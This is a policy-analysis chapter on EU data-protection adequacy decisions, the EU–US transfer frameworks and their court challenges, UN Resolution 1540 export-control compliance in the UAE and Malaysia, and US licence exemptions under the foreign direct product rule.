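The European Union controls exports of personal data much as other governments control exports of missile parts. A European company may send customer records abroad only if it has a legal basis. An adequacy decision provides that basis for transfers to a whole country, so it works like a licence exemption. Several governments have rewritten laws or rebuilt regulators to get an adequacy decision. Unlike the suppliers in the earlier cases, the EU has a court that can cancel access the Commission would prefer to keep.

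### From the 1995 directive to Article 45

In 1995 the EU adopted a directive, a law that each member state had to write into its own legislation. Its Article 25 barred transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, since companies could otherwise escape European rules by processing data elsewhere. According to *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026), the first adequacy decisions came on 26 July 2000. They covered Switzerland and an American scheme called Safe Harbor.

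The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and moved the condition to Article 45. By then the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had defined the test. It ruled in 2015 that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection inside the EU. The foreign rules may look different, but they have to work about as well. Under Article 45 the Commission must consider:

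- the country's rule of law and human rights, including its government's access to data and what individuals can do about it;
- whether it has an independent supervisory authority that functions effectively;
- its international commitments.

The requirement for an authority goes further than many access conditions, because a government has to build an institution as well as pass a law. The procedure, which the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out, runs as follows:

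1. The Commission studies the country's system, often negotiates changes for years, and publishes a draft decision.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion. The Commission does not have to follow it.
3. Representatives of the member states vote.
4. The Commission adopts the decision, and data can flow as if between two EU countries.
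5. The Commission reviews the decision at least every four years, and can suspend, amend or repeal it if protection lapses.

### What a decision is worth

Without an adequacy decision, a European company needs another legal tool for its transfers. It usually signs standard contractual clauses, a text written by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises to follow European rules. The company must also judge whether the recipient's government could override those promises and, if so, add protection such as encryption. The GDPR has exceptions for occasional transfers, but they rarely help a website that sends data abroad continuously.

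In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook data to the United States under standard contractual clauses. Most companies face ordinary paperwork rather than fines. *The Cost of Data Inadequacy* (2020), by the New Economics Foundation and University College London, estimated that British companies would pay between £1 billion and £1.6 billion in total if the EU refused Britain an adequacy decision after Brexit. A very small business would pay about £3,000 and a large one about £163,000.

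In *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (2023), Ferracane, Hoekman, van der Marel and Santi estimated the effect of adequacy decisions on trade. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them. This kind of model can control for anything that affects a country's trade with all its partners, such as a boom in its software industry, before comparing pairs of countries with and without adequacy. Adequacy was associated with roughly 6 to 14 percent more digital trade, equivalent to a fall in trade costs of up to 9 percent. Some of the increase came from trade among the countries that held adequacy decisions.

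Selection effects may inflate these figures. In 2017 the Commission announced that it would choose partners partly by the size of their trade with the EU, so fast-growing trade may have led to some adequacy decisions. The group was also small, and the United States, which dominates digital services, repeatedly entered and left it. Even the lowest estimate implies a more tangible reward than a seat in the Missile Technology Control Regime.

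### What applicants changed

South Korea made the largest institutional change. It had passed a strict privacy law in 2011, but ministries shared enforcement, and the privacy regulator could do little more than advise. Talks with the EU stalled twice because of this. Korea first proposed its interior ministry as the enforcer, then a narrower decision covering online businesses under its communications regulator, but neither body was independent enough. In January 2020 the National Assembly made the privacy regulator independent and gave it the enforcement powers, effective that August. Talks concluded in March 2021, and Wery (2021), in *RGPD : la Corée est déclarée « pays adéquat »*, reported the decision that December.

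The EU had named the institution Korea lacked, and Korea then created it, which closely fits an access condition. But the same package of laws also let companies use pseudonymised data for research, which Korean industry wanted. The EU probably influenced the regulator's design more than the decision to reform.

The regulator has since punished large companies. In September 2022 it fined Google and Meta a combined total of about 100 billion won, then roughly $70 million, over the data they collected for targeted advertising. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom, the country's biggest mobile carrier, about 135 billion won after a breach that exposed more than 23 million subscribers. These fines go well beyond adopting a law on paper, but both cases also benefited Koreans, so the government had its own reasons to allow them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission concluded first review of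 South Korea adequacy decision* (2026) records that the Commission found in July 2026 that Korea was still adequate. The EDPB adopted its own statement on the review in November, and *Actualité du CEPD*, from the French regulator CNIL, describes it as mainly an assessment of changes to Korean law.

Japan conceded less. Instead of amending its data protection law, it issued supplementary rules that bind companies only when they handle data from the EU. Japan had set up an independent regulator in 2016, but its law at the time gave people no right to see or correct records that a company would delete within six months, and it did not class trade union membership or sexual orientation as sensitive. The rules closed both gaps for data from the EU. When the EU's adequacy decision took effect in January 2019, Japanese companies had to protect that data more strictly than their domestic customers'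 data.

Austria had done something similar in the 1980s, when it controlled re-exports of American goods but not its own exports. In both cases the applicant satisfied the supplier with as little burden at home as possible. Japan later went further, ending the six-month exception for all personal data in an amendment passed in 2020. Its regulator has relied mostly on guidance and recommendations, and could not impose administrative fines when the adequacy decision took effect.

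Israel, which the European Commission recognised as adequate in 2011, issued special rules for European data in 2023, while the Commission was reviewing its older adequacy decisions. A 2024 amendment then gave the Israeli regulator power to impose substantial fines for breaches involving any personal data, not only data from Europe. New Zealand changed one rule to qualify. In 2010 it allowed its privacy commissioner to block the re-export of foreign data through the country, and the Commission recognised it as adequate in 2012.

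Argentina, which the Commission has recognised as adequate since 2003, has changed much less. Its privacy law of 2000 set a top fine of 100,000 pesos, which was worth $100,000 at the time and little more than $100 by the beginning of 2024. Replacement bills sent to Congress in 2018 and 2023 did not pass. In January 2024 the Commission kept Argentina's adequacy decision and the ten others made under the directive. Digital Watch's *European Commission maintains adequacy decisions for data flows to 11 countries* reports that the Commission pointed to reforms inspired by the GDPR, and some of the eleven had rewritten their laws. Including its reviews of Japan, the United States and South Korea, the Commission has completed fourteen and found every country adequate. Some of these countries may have kept their promises, but Argentina's fines suggest that the Commission is also lenient.

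Brazil is the most recent country to receive an EU adequacy decision. Its 2018 privacy law drew heavily on the GDPR, but the regulator it set up began inside the president's office. Brazil made the regulator a separate public body in 2022, three years before the formal adequacy procedure opened in September 2025. The EDPB's opinion found Brazilian law closely aligned with the GDPR. The two sides then adopted matching decisions on 26 and 27 January 2026 (Kanstinger 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

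In July 2023, Brazil's data protection regulator issued its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), to a telemarketing company. A year later, it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order only after Meta agreed to make it easier for users to object.

Britain already had the EU's rules when it left, so its condition for access is not to drift too far from them. CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions* reports that the Commission renewed the British decisions in December 2025, but only until 27 December 2031. They will lapse then unless the Commission extends them, whereas its other adequacy decisions stay in force unless it acts to end them.

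### The United States and the two annulments

The United States has no general federal privacy law, yet it has held an adequacy decision for most of the time since 2000. European businesses depend heavily on American cloud and advertising services, so a refusal would hurt the European Union as well as the United States. The Commission instead agreed to three successive arrangements, each covering only companies that sign up. A company publicly promises to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against it for deception if it breaks that promise.

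| Arrangement | In force | New American safeguard against surveillance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | None | Annulled in Schrems I |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Ombudsperson in the State Department | Annulled in Schrems II |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Limits on intelligence gathering, and a review court | Appeal pending |

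At first, organisations adopted Safe Harbor largely on paper. In 2008 Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked the 1,597 organisations on the official list and found that only 348 met the scheme's basic requirements.

American surveillance led to the end of Safe Harbor. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how American agencies obtained data from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had declared Safe Harbor adequate. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that a Commission decision cannot prevent a regulator from examining a complaint, though only the Court can annul the decision. It then annulled the Safe Harbor decision because American law allowed authorities general access to the content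 of communications and gave Europeans no way to challenge it.

The Court annulled the Privacy Shield for similar reasons in July 2020. It found that American surveillance powers went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was neither independent of the government nor able to bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) says both rulings found that American practice fell short on privacy and redress.

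President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited signals intelligence, the interception of communications, to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints and issue decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. This was a substantial concession, since few access conditions have changed a great power's intelligence rules. But a later president can revoke the order, and Congress did not narrow Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel American providers to hand over foreigners' communications.

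Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework. He also sits on the board of the French regulator but sued in his personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). Latombe argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to Baker McKenzie, the judges accepted that the review court could check surveillance after the data had been collected.

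Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and a ruling was still pending in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Data Privacy Framework remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations.

### Has the basis of the framework weakened?

Biden's order called for the attorney general to consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small body that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, on the choice of review court judges. It also invited the board to check the agencies' new rules and to review every year how the complaints system was working. The Commission therefore had an American body outside the intelligence agencies that could report on whether they followed the rules.

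In January 2025 the Trump administration told the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign and dismissed those who did not. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that the board then had four of its five members and needed three to conduct oversight business. Only one member, a Republican, was left. Two of those dismissed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled for them in May, warning that removal at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. An appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July and then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in a similar one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's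 *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

That similar case, Trump v. Slaughter, concerned the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The ruling affects the commercial half of the framework, because the FTC enforces the companies' promises. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems's campaign group noyb counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC, and asked the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the EDPB urged the Commission to review the framework, pointing out that the decision describes FTC commissioners as removable only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

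Officials on both sides dispute that this matters much. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said in November 2026 that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises exactly as before. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side and did not affect government access, and that the Commission was still assessing it.

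Their argument describes daily practice reasonably well, but the Article 45 test covers a supervisory authority's independence as well as its effectiveness. An agency is less likely to pass if the president can dismiss its leaders at will, even if it has not yet dropped a case. Klingvall's distinction also does not cover the privacy board, which matters for government access. LeBlanc told Just Security that the American assurances had relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

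Other information about surveillance has become scarcer too. In March 2026 the secret court that approves American foreign surveillance renewed the Section 702 programme for a year, and a US senator has said that its ruling "found major compliance problems". The government had still not published the ruling in late November, more than two months after the legal deadline (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The limits in Biden's order and the review court still exist, but the basis of the decision is weaker than in 2023 because Europeans now have much less evidence that the agencies respect them.

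This decline may not help Latombe. The General Court judged the decision by the American law in force when the Commission adopted it in 2023, before the dismissals. The judges added that the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal the decision if the law changes later, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor*. But the Court of Justice took later events into account in Schrems I, which reached it as a question from an Irish judge. A new complaint to a regulator might reach Luxembourg by the same route, so it is the better way to raise the events of 2025 and 2026. Schrems said in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting a challenge, but he had not filed it by November.

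### What a court adds to enforcement

Supplier clubs often noticed breaches but did not act on them, which kept *p*, the chance of losing access, low. The Commission has shown the same reluctance. In November 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, it published thirteen recommendations for repairing Safe Harbor but left the scheme running. The European Parliament called for its suspension four months later, without effect. The scheme ended only after a student's complaint led the Court of Justice to declare it invalid. A private litigant has no trade relationship to protect, and the Court does not have to negotiate with Washington afterwards. It can also invalidate a decision without the consensus that supplier clubs need.

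The penalty is milder than it looks, however, because the supplier can grant access again. The Commission replaced Safe Harbor within nine months and the Privacy Shield within three years. The United States has therefore had an adequacy decision for about 22 and a half of the 26 years since July 2000, and companies could use contractual clauses in the gaps. The Irish regulator, for example, ordered Meta to stop its transfers as well as pay the fine, but the Commission adopted the new framework two months later, before the deadline for stopping.

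Both annulments still led to American concessions, the ombudsperson after the first and Biden's order and the review court after the second. A supplier that can say its own court will not accept less is in a stronger bargaining position, since it cannot simply trade the demand away.

Courts can also review an adequacy decision only when someone brings a case. Every major ruling on adequacy has concerned the United States, because Facebook's data transfers and Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance gave campaigners a reason to sue. No one has brought a case to the EU's Court of Justice over the size of Argentina's data protection fines.

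### Many privacy laws, few adequate countries

EU adequacy decisions cover sixteen countries and territories and one international body, the European Patent Organisation. Far more countries have privacy laws. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 89 in early 2012, 145 in 2021 and 172 in 2025. About 30 of the 172 belong to the EU or the wider European Economic Area and need no decision. Only about one in ten of the rest has one. The United States has a decision but is not in Greenleaf's count because it lacks a general national privacy law.

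The prospect of adequacy can hardly explain most of these laws. More than 80 countries adopted one between 2012 and 2025, but the Commission approved only a handful of new countries in that period, and many of the adopting countries traded too little with the EU to interest it. Yet their laws resemble Europe's. In a 2012 article, Greenleaf checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten features that distinguished European standards from weaker international ones, and found that the average law had about seven.

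The European model could also have spread in several other ways. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a data protection treaty that countries elsewhere can join, and Senegal, Mauritius and Morocco have done so without receiving adequacy decisions. West African states agreed common privacy rules in 2010. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how multinational companies that must follow European rules for European customers often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. They then have less reason to resist similar laws at home, and may even support them to burden local rivals. Domestic scandals and data breaches can also prompt legislation, and a lawmaker who needs a bill quickly can adapt a well-known text.

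A country can copy a data protection law without enforcing it. The Seychelles passed a data protection act in 2003 and never brought it into force. South Africa passed its act in 2013 but gave companies until July 2021 to comply. Neither country had an EU decision at stake, so these delays are not evidence that conditional access fails, but they do show that the number of statutes passed is a poor measure of protection. Adequacy adds a check that copying a law does not, because the Commission examines who enforces the law and whether the government can dismiss them.

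Kenya is now going through that check. Its 2019 law largely mirrors the GDPR, and its data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said few areas needed attention (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*). She also stressed that an independent authority matters for the result. In November 2026 the two sides announced progress towards the first such arrangement between the EU and an African country (McGrath and Kassait, 2026, *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath*).

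Kenya's data regulator was fining companies before the country's adequacy talks with the EU began in May 2024, according to CADE's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments*. It fined the phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fined a school, a nightclub and a digital lender a total of about 9.4 million shillings (about $64,000). The EU therefore seems to be rewarding enforcement that Kenya had started for its own reasons. Whether the regulator later becomes more independent will be a better test of what the offer can change.

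## Export controls as a duty for every state, and what the statistics show, 2004 to today

South Korea rebuilt its privacy regulator to obtain an adequacy decision, a benefit that the EU could withhold. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, offers no such benefit. It requires every member state to pass laws controlling exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not the state wants anything from a supplier. Its results give a rough idea of how far states will go without such a benefit.

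### What Resolution 1540 requires

Gibson and Shirazyan, in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, link the resolution to the attacks of September 2001 and the discovery of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. Khan had supplied governments, and the Council wanted to stop terrorists from buying through similar channels. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states without asking them to sign a treaty. Each state must:

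- give no support to terrorists or other private groups that seek these weapons or the means to deliver them;
- make such activity a crime;
- guard sensitive materials, police its borders, and control exports, re-exports and goods in transit, with penalties for violations.

The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining either word. Jones and Karreth point out that it calls on states to draw up control lists only when necessary, and does not refer them to the lists of the four regimes. Very different laws can therefore satisfy it. It also prescribes no sanctions for states that fall short, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a brief from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Another Stimson brief calls the resolution a "sweeping, unfunded nonproliferation mandate".

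Without a prize, *B* drops out of the earlier calculation of when a government adopts controls. Let *r* be the embarrassment and diplomatic pressure a state faces for having no law, and *s* the state's own security benefit from controls. The government's net benefit is −*r* if it refuses, −*c* if it adopts controls only on paper, and *s* − *c* − *k* if it also enforces them. A government that sees little benefit for itself will still pass a law if *r* is greater than *c*, but it will enforce the law only if *s* is greater than *k*. The resolution should therefore produce many laws, but enforcement mostly in states that already had their own reasons for it.

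### Reports, matrices and American help

The Council set up a committee of its fifteen members and gave states six months to report to it. Experts enter each state's measures in a matrix, a long table of the resolution's requirements, and mark an X where they find a law or agency that meets a requirement. The committee does not send inspectors, so an X shows only that a measure exists.

States have been slow to implement Resolution 1540. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a study from George Mason University, found that states had carried out fewer than half of the obligations in the 1540 Committee's records. According to *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), a ranking of national control systems, the committee had confirmed that about 119 countries had a means of enforcing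 rules on nuclear-related goods in transit, and that 88 had one for transshipment, where goods change ships or planes on the way.

Much of the help has come from EXBS, the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme. It began with the former Soviet states in the late 1990s and spread to dozens of countries. American officials and contractors help governments draft laws, train licensing and customs officers, supply inspection equipment and explain the rules to companies. Unlike section 5(k) benefits in the 1980s, this help does not require a country to run good controls first.

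Help with drafting lowers *c*, so a state that would otherwise have refused may pass a law that it does not enforce. Training and equipment lower *k*, so they can also encourage enforcement, but only if the government has some reason to want it. It is hard to say how often this has happened. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called for better data on the results of American work against nuclear smuggling networks.

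### Why some states build controls and others do not

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that most governments intend to keep their commitments and fall short because the rules are unclear or they lack money and staff. If so, assistance is the best remedy. Downs and colleagues argue instead that demanding rules need punishment behind them, which would make threats or rewards more effective.

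Stinnett, Early and colleagues (2011) tested such explanations in *Complying by Denying* by comparing countries' export control systems. They found that states with greater capacity, meaning more economic and administrative resources, had built stronger controls. This finding supports the case for programmes such as EXBS.

Capacity and incentives are hard to separate when comparing states. Wealthy, well-run states also make more of the listed goods, trade more with the United States and Europe, and are more likely to hold or want seats in the regimes. A lack of capacity cannot explain delays in capable states either. Malaysia took six years to pass a comprehensive law after 2004, although it had a competent civil service and a large electronics industry, and neighbouring Singapore already had such a law.

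### Does a control law cost trade?

Many governments hesitated because they expected controls to reduce their exports or their imports of foreign technology. The State Department had a stake in a reassuring result, because it commissioned Jones and Karreth's study to help EXBS answer these worries.

Jones and Karreth studied fourteen countries that passed comprehensive export control laws between 1997 and 2005. Ten were formerly communist states in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, such as Bulgaria, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, and the other four were Singapore, Israel, India and Pakistan. Few governments publish statistics on dual-use trade, so they instead used 219 categories of goods that the US Census Bureau classes as advanced technology. They added up each country's trade in these goods with the United States and the fifteen countries that made up the EU before 2004, and compared the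 three years before the law with the three years after.

Their model explains the logarithm of trade using a separate baseline for each country, a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the law is in place, and controls for the size and wealth of the economy, population, industry's share of output, foreign investment and the previous year's trade. The law's coefficient can be converted into a percentage change in trade, and its standard error gives the range of changes that the data cannot rule out at the usual 95 percent level.

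| Trade in advanced technology | Coefficient (standard error) | Estimated change after the law | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to the United States | 0.198 (0.366) | +22% | −40% to +150% |
| Imports from the United States | 0.387 (0.604) | +47% | −55% to +380% |
| Exports to the EU-15 | 0.048 (0.554) | +5% | −65% to +210% |
| Imports from the EU-15 | 0.432 (0.171) | +54% | +10% to +115% |

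None of the four estimates is negative, but the ranges are too wide to support Jones and Karreth's firm conclusion that control laws did not harm this trade. On these figures, a law could have cut exports to the United States by more than a third without the study finding significant harm.

The rise in imports from the EU is the only clear result. Jones and Karreth suggest that European governments grant more licences when they trust the buyer's controls. This is plausible, and it is the main benefit that supporters of export controls promise to poorer countries. But several countries in the sample were growing closer to the EU for other reasons, and Bulgaria joined it in 2007. The model does not account for trade agreements, which Jones and Karreth list among the variables they left out, or for the general growth of technology trade in those years.

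Only about 25 of the 219 categories contained controlled goods, so any effect on controlled trade could be too small to see in the total. The study also dates adoption from the year a country passed its law, even if the country enforced it poorly. A law that is barely enforced costs exporters almost nothing, so finding no harm from such laws is little evidence about the cost of well-enforced ones.

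### Laws and enforcement in the Peddling Peril Index

Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, try to score enforcement separately. They rate 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators in the latest edition of their index, which is based on information from 2022 and 2023. A country can earn up to 1,300 points: 400 for enforcement, 400 for preventing the financing of weapons programmes, 200 for its laws, 200 for its ability to monitor trade and 100 for its treaty commitments.

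The average score rose from 546 in 2021 to 579. Countries earned 63 percent of the available points for laws but only 42 percent for enforcement. The figure for laws is somewhat inflated by points for ordinary trade paperwork, such as certificates of origin. Only 76 countries had an export control law that covered both nuclear goods and nuclear-related dual-use goods, nearly twenty years after the resolution required effective controls.

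The gap is much wider in some countries than in others:

| Country | Laws (out of 200) | Enforcement (out of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 198 | 359 |
| Singapore | 192 | 348 |
| United Arab Emirates | 200 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 198 | 305 |
| India | 189 | 250 |
| Pakistan | 196 | 126 |
| China | 197 | 58 |
| Russia | 188 | −105 |

All eight have almost the same score for laws, so a ranking based only on statutes would put China beside France. Russia's score is negative because the index subtracts points for offences such as government-approved evasion of controls.

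The enforcement scores are less reliable than they look, because governments seldom publish the licences they refuse. The index therefore relies heavily on substitutes, including corruption rankings, Interpol membership and whether police may work undercover. A country also earns points if none of its companies is on certain American and EU sanctions lists, which partly reflect foreign policy. Taking part in EXBS training or its EU equivalent earns 15 of the 215 raw points for enforcement, or 7 percent, so the index partly counts assistance as if it were enforcement.

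In the doctoral dissertation *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, Starks (2024) collected more than 800 violations of American export rules from 2007 to 2022 and mapped the countries through which the goods had passed. Starks found mixed evidence that belonging to more regimes makes a country more likely to receive illicit dual-use goods, though smugglers might be expected to avoid regime members if those members enforced their rules strictly. Members also buy more technology, which creates more opportunities to smuggle it. The data contain only the cases that American authorities discovered and published, so they partly reflect where those authorities looked.

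### The United Arab Emirates: a threat and a nuclear agreement

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia, trading hubs that later became important buyers of AI chips, passed export control laws under American pressure. Khan's network had used Dubai as a trading base, and goods for Iran also passed through the city. Resolution 1540 required the UAE to have export controls from 2004, but it did not pass an export control law until 2007.

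On 26 February 2007 the US Department of Commerce asked for public comments on a new category in its export rules, "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Export Law Blog (2007) listed the factors that would put a country in this category, including a large volume of goods in transit, inadequate controls and a demonstrated inability to stop diversion. Exporters to a listed country could have expected to need more licences and face closer checks, on a range of goods much wider than those related to weapons.

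The UAE cabinet approved a draft export control law at about the same time. According to a press report quoted by Export Law Blog, an American official had already told colleagues that the UAE would not be on the list. The law followed in August. The Commerce Department never put the category into effect, and Albright and colleagues say it did not need to, because the targeted countries created control systems.

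This matches the definition of an access condition, since the UAE stood to lose easier access to American goods if it did nothing. It also supports Miller's argument that threats often work before anyone carries them out. However, the draft law was ready so soon that the government must have begun work on it before the notice appeared, so the notice probably sped up work already under way. The UAE also had another reason to show that it was a reliable partner, because a year earlier opposition in Congress had forced a Dubai company to resell the American port operations it had just acquired.

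The UAE also wanted nuclear power. Its agreement with the United States, signed in 2009, allowed American nuclear exports and committed the UAE not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. That December it awarded a South Korean group the contract for its first four reactors. The UAE gave up little by making this pledge, since it had no enrichment plant to close and had already said in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad. The pledge is nonetheless easy to check, and few others have made it. Albright and colleagues count only the UAE and Taiwan as having such a provision and give both extra points for it, which accounts for part of the UAE's perfect score for laws.

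The government then began enforcement. It set up a licensing committee in 2009, seized North Korean weapons from a ship bound for Iran that summer, and said in 2010 that it had closed about 40 firms that had broken UN sanctions on Iran. Trade with Iran was profitable for Dubai, so the closures are some evidence of the fifth step of adoption, refusing profitable sales. But the UAE regarded Iran as a threat, and *s* was large for it, so the closures do not show that the government would stop sales that worried only the United States. By 2023 American and European officials were pressing it to stop re-exports of controlled electronics to Russia, even as the index gave it 78 percent for enforcement.

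### Malaysia: six years from scandal to law

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A factory near Kuala Lumpur had made them for Khan's network. Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for, and the government took no action against it. The case was awkward because the prime minister's son was a leading shareholder in the parent company. The Malaysian government protested when President Bush mentioned Malaysia in a speech in February 2004.

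American officials urged Malaysia to tighten its controls that month, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April. Malaysia let American customs officers work at its ports and reported to the resolution's committee. But over the next six years it did not pass a comprehensive export control law, despite its duty under the resolution and American requests. It had little to gain in security from policing other people's weapons programmes and feared losing trade.

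In April 2009 Najib Razak became prime minister and sought closer ties with Washington, where Barack Obama had just taken office and made nuclear security a priority. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before Najib attended Obama's nuclear security summit. Obama congratulated him there, and that October Malaysia joined the United States and other countries in negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement.

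The dates suggest that political and economic rewards led to the law when the duty alone had not, although a new leader who took office in the same period may have wanted it anyway. No public agreement made the meeting or the trade talks conditional on the law. The arrangement was therefore looser than section 5(k), which tied each benefit to named controls.

The act was severe on paper, with the death penalty for some weapons-related exports that caused a death. Malaysia modelled its control list on the EU's, and its trade ministry ran the new system with several specialist agencies. Before 2022 the two hubs had reached these steps:

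| Step of adoption | United Arab Emirates | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | 2007, replaced by a new decree in 2021 | 2010 |
| 2. Current control list | Yes | Yes, modelled on the EU's |
| 3. Licensing office | Yes, set up from 2009 | Yes, licensing from 2011 |
| 4. Inspections and prosecutions | In part: seizures and closed firms, few public trials | In part: few public prosecutions |
| 5. Refusing profitable sales | Some evidence, mainly against Iran | No clear public evidence |

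The UAE's first law also lacked a catch-all clause, which lets officials stop unlisted goods meant for a weapons programme. According to the index, the country gained one only recently. Without such a clause, a buyer could order parts that fell just below the technical limits on the list.

### Technology denial

Governments in developing countries often saw export controls as a way for rich states to keep technology to themselves. In 2000 ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, complained of "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" of goods for peaceful use. The Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, argued in 2004 that controls protected the North's hold on the biotechnology market. Jones and Karreth describe how the complaint changed after Resolution 1540, when governments that now had to adopt controls themselves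 worried that doing so would slow their growth. Some diplomats also objected that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for every state.

Supporters of the resolution reply that its preamble says it should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. They also argue that controls should bring in more technology, because suppliers are more willing to sell sensitive goods to a country that can stop their diversion. Singapore's representative told a conference in Tokyo in 2007 that the country's trade had grown after it introduced its export control law. Jones and Karreth are cautious about such remarks, since these refer to the whole economy. An earlier study by Richard Cupitt, a specialist in export controls, looked at American sales of goods related to chemical and biological weapons to nine critics of the system, including India and Iran.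 It found no sign that controls had seriously held back the nine countries' development, but it covered only one supplier and a few chemicals.

These replies answer the newer complaint better than the older one. They suggest that a developing country loses little trade by passing a control law, but they do not show that suppliers will treat it fairly afterwards. Matthew Fuhrmann studied American dual-use exports to 128 countries over ten years and found that the buyer's political system helped to explain who received them, and that alliance with the United States was a strong predictor. India also got far better terms than Pakistan, although their laws were similar.

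Supplier behaviour has since made the objection harder to answer. *Going it Alone*, an article in the journal Contemporary Security Policy, describes how the United States promoted the resolution while increasingly enforcing its own rules abroad. A commentary from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the regimes' controls were "country-agnostic", based on shared security reasons and not aimed at any one country. It warns that controls aimed at particular states weaken that basis. A developing country that adopts the suppliers' lists today may end up enforcing one side's restrictions in a dispute between its largest trading partners.

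## Licence exemptions for countries with matching controls, 2022 to 2024

Since 2022 the United States has rewarded countries that adopt controls like its own on certain goods. The US Commerce Department adds them to a published list, and companies trading with or from them need fewer American licences. Resolution 1540 required every state to control exports but offered nothing in return. The Commerce Department's lists are dated, which makes them an unusually clear record of which governments qualified and when.

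### The foreign direct product rule

An exemption benefits a foreign company only if American licensing applies to it. The foreign direct product rule extends that licensing to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. A Korean chip designed with American software may therefore need an American licence even if it is shipped directly from South Korea to Russia. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers. The Trump administration had used the rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

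On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commerce Department introduced two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). The first covers the whole of Russia and applies when the seller knows that a product is going there or into equipment made there. The second covers sales to listed Russian military buyers, including sales of goods that are on no control list, except food and medicine. Officials would refuse most licence applications under the first version and all of them under the second. They expected the first to bring in 2,000 extra applications a year, compared with 350 from the new limits on items already under American jurisdiction.

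The same document exempted 32 countries from both versions: the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. The department had decided that they were committed to adopting substantially similar controls. It acknowledged that some had not yet done so, and those countries received the exemption in return for a promise. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined the list that April, and Taiwan joined later.

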